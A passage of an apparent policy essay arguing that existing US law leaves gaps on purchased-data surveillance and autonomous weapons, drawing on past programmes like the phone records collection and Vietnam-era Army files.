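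The opposing case relies on the same history. The phone records programme ran for more than a decade before an ordinary court ruled on its legality, and the ruling came only because someone had leaked the programme's existence. During the Vietnam War, the Army kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, including civil rights and anti-war activists, according to Just Security. This required some 1,500 agents. A similar programme today could buy most of its information and would need far fewer people, so fewer would be in a position to object.

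Autonomous weapons raise the same concern. Astral Codex Ten argues that soldiers restrain a would-be dictator because they might refuse an order to fire on protesters. The law depends on such refusals, since it requires soldiers to disobey clearly unlawful orders. An autonomous weapon would carry out the order unless someone had built it to refuse.

On surveillance, the case that existing law leaves gaps is stronger than the case that it already forbids what the red lines forbid. Agencies already buy the data, the main safeguards leave the decision to the agency, and people on a list have almost no way to challenge it. On weapons, the two cases are closer, because the law of armed conflict forbids the worst uses and no language model is known to be choosing and attacking targets on its own. But the only rule written specifically for autonomous weapons is a directive that Hegseth can rewrite,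 and the president has ordered him to do so.
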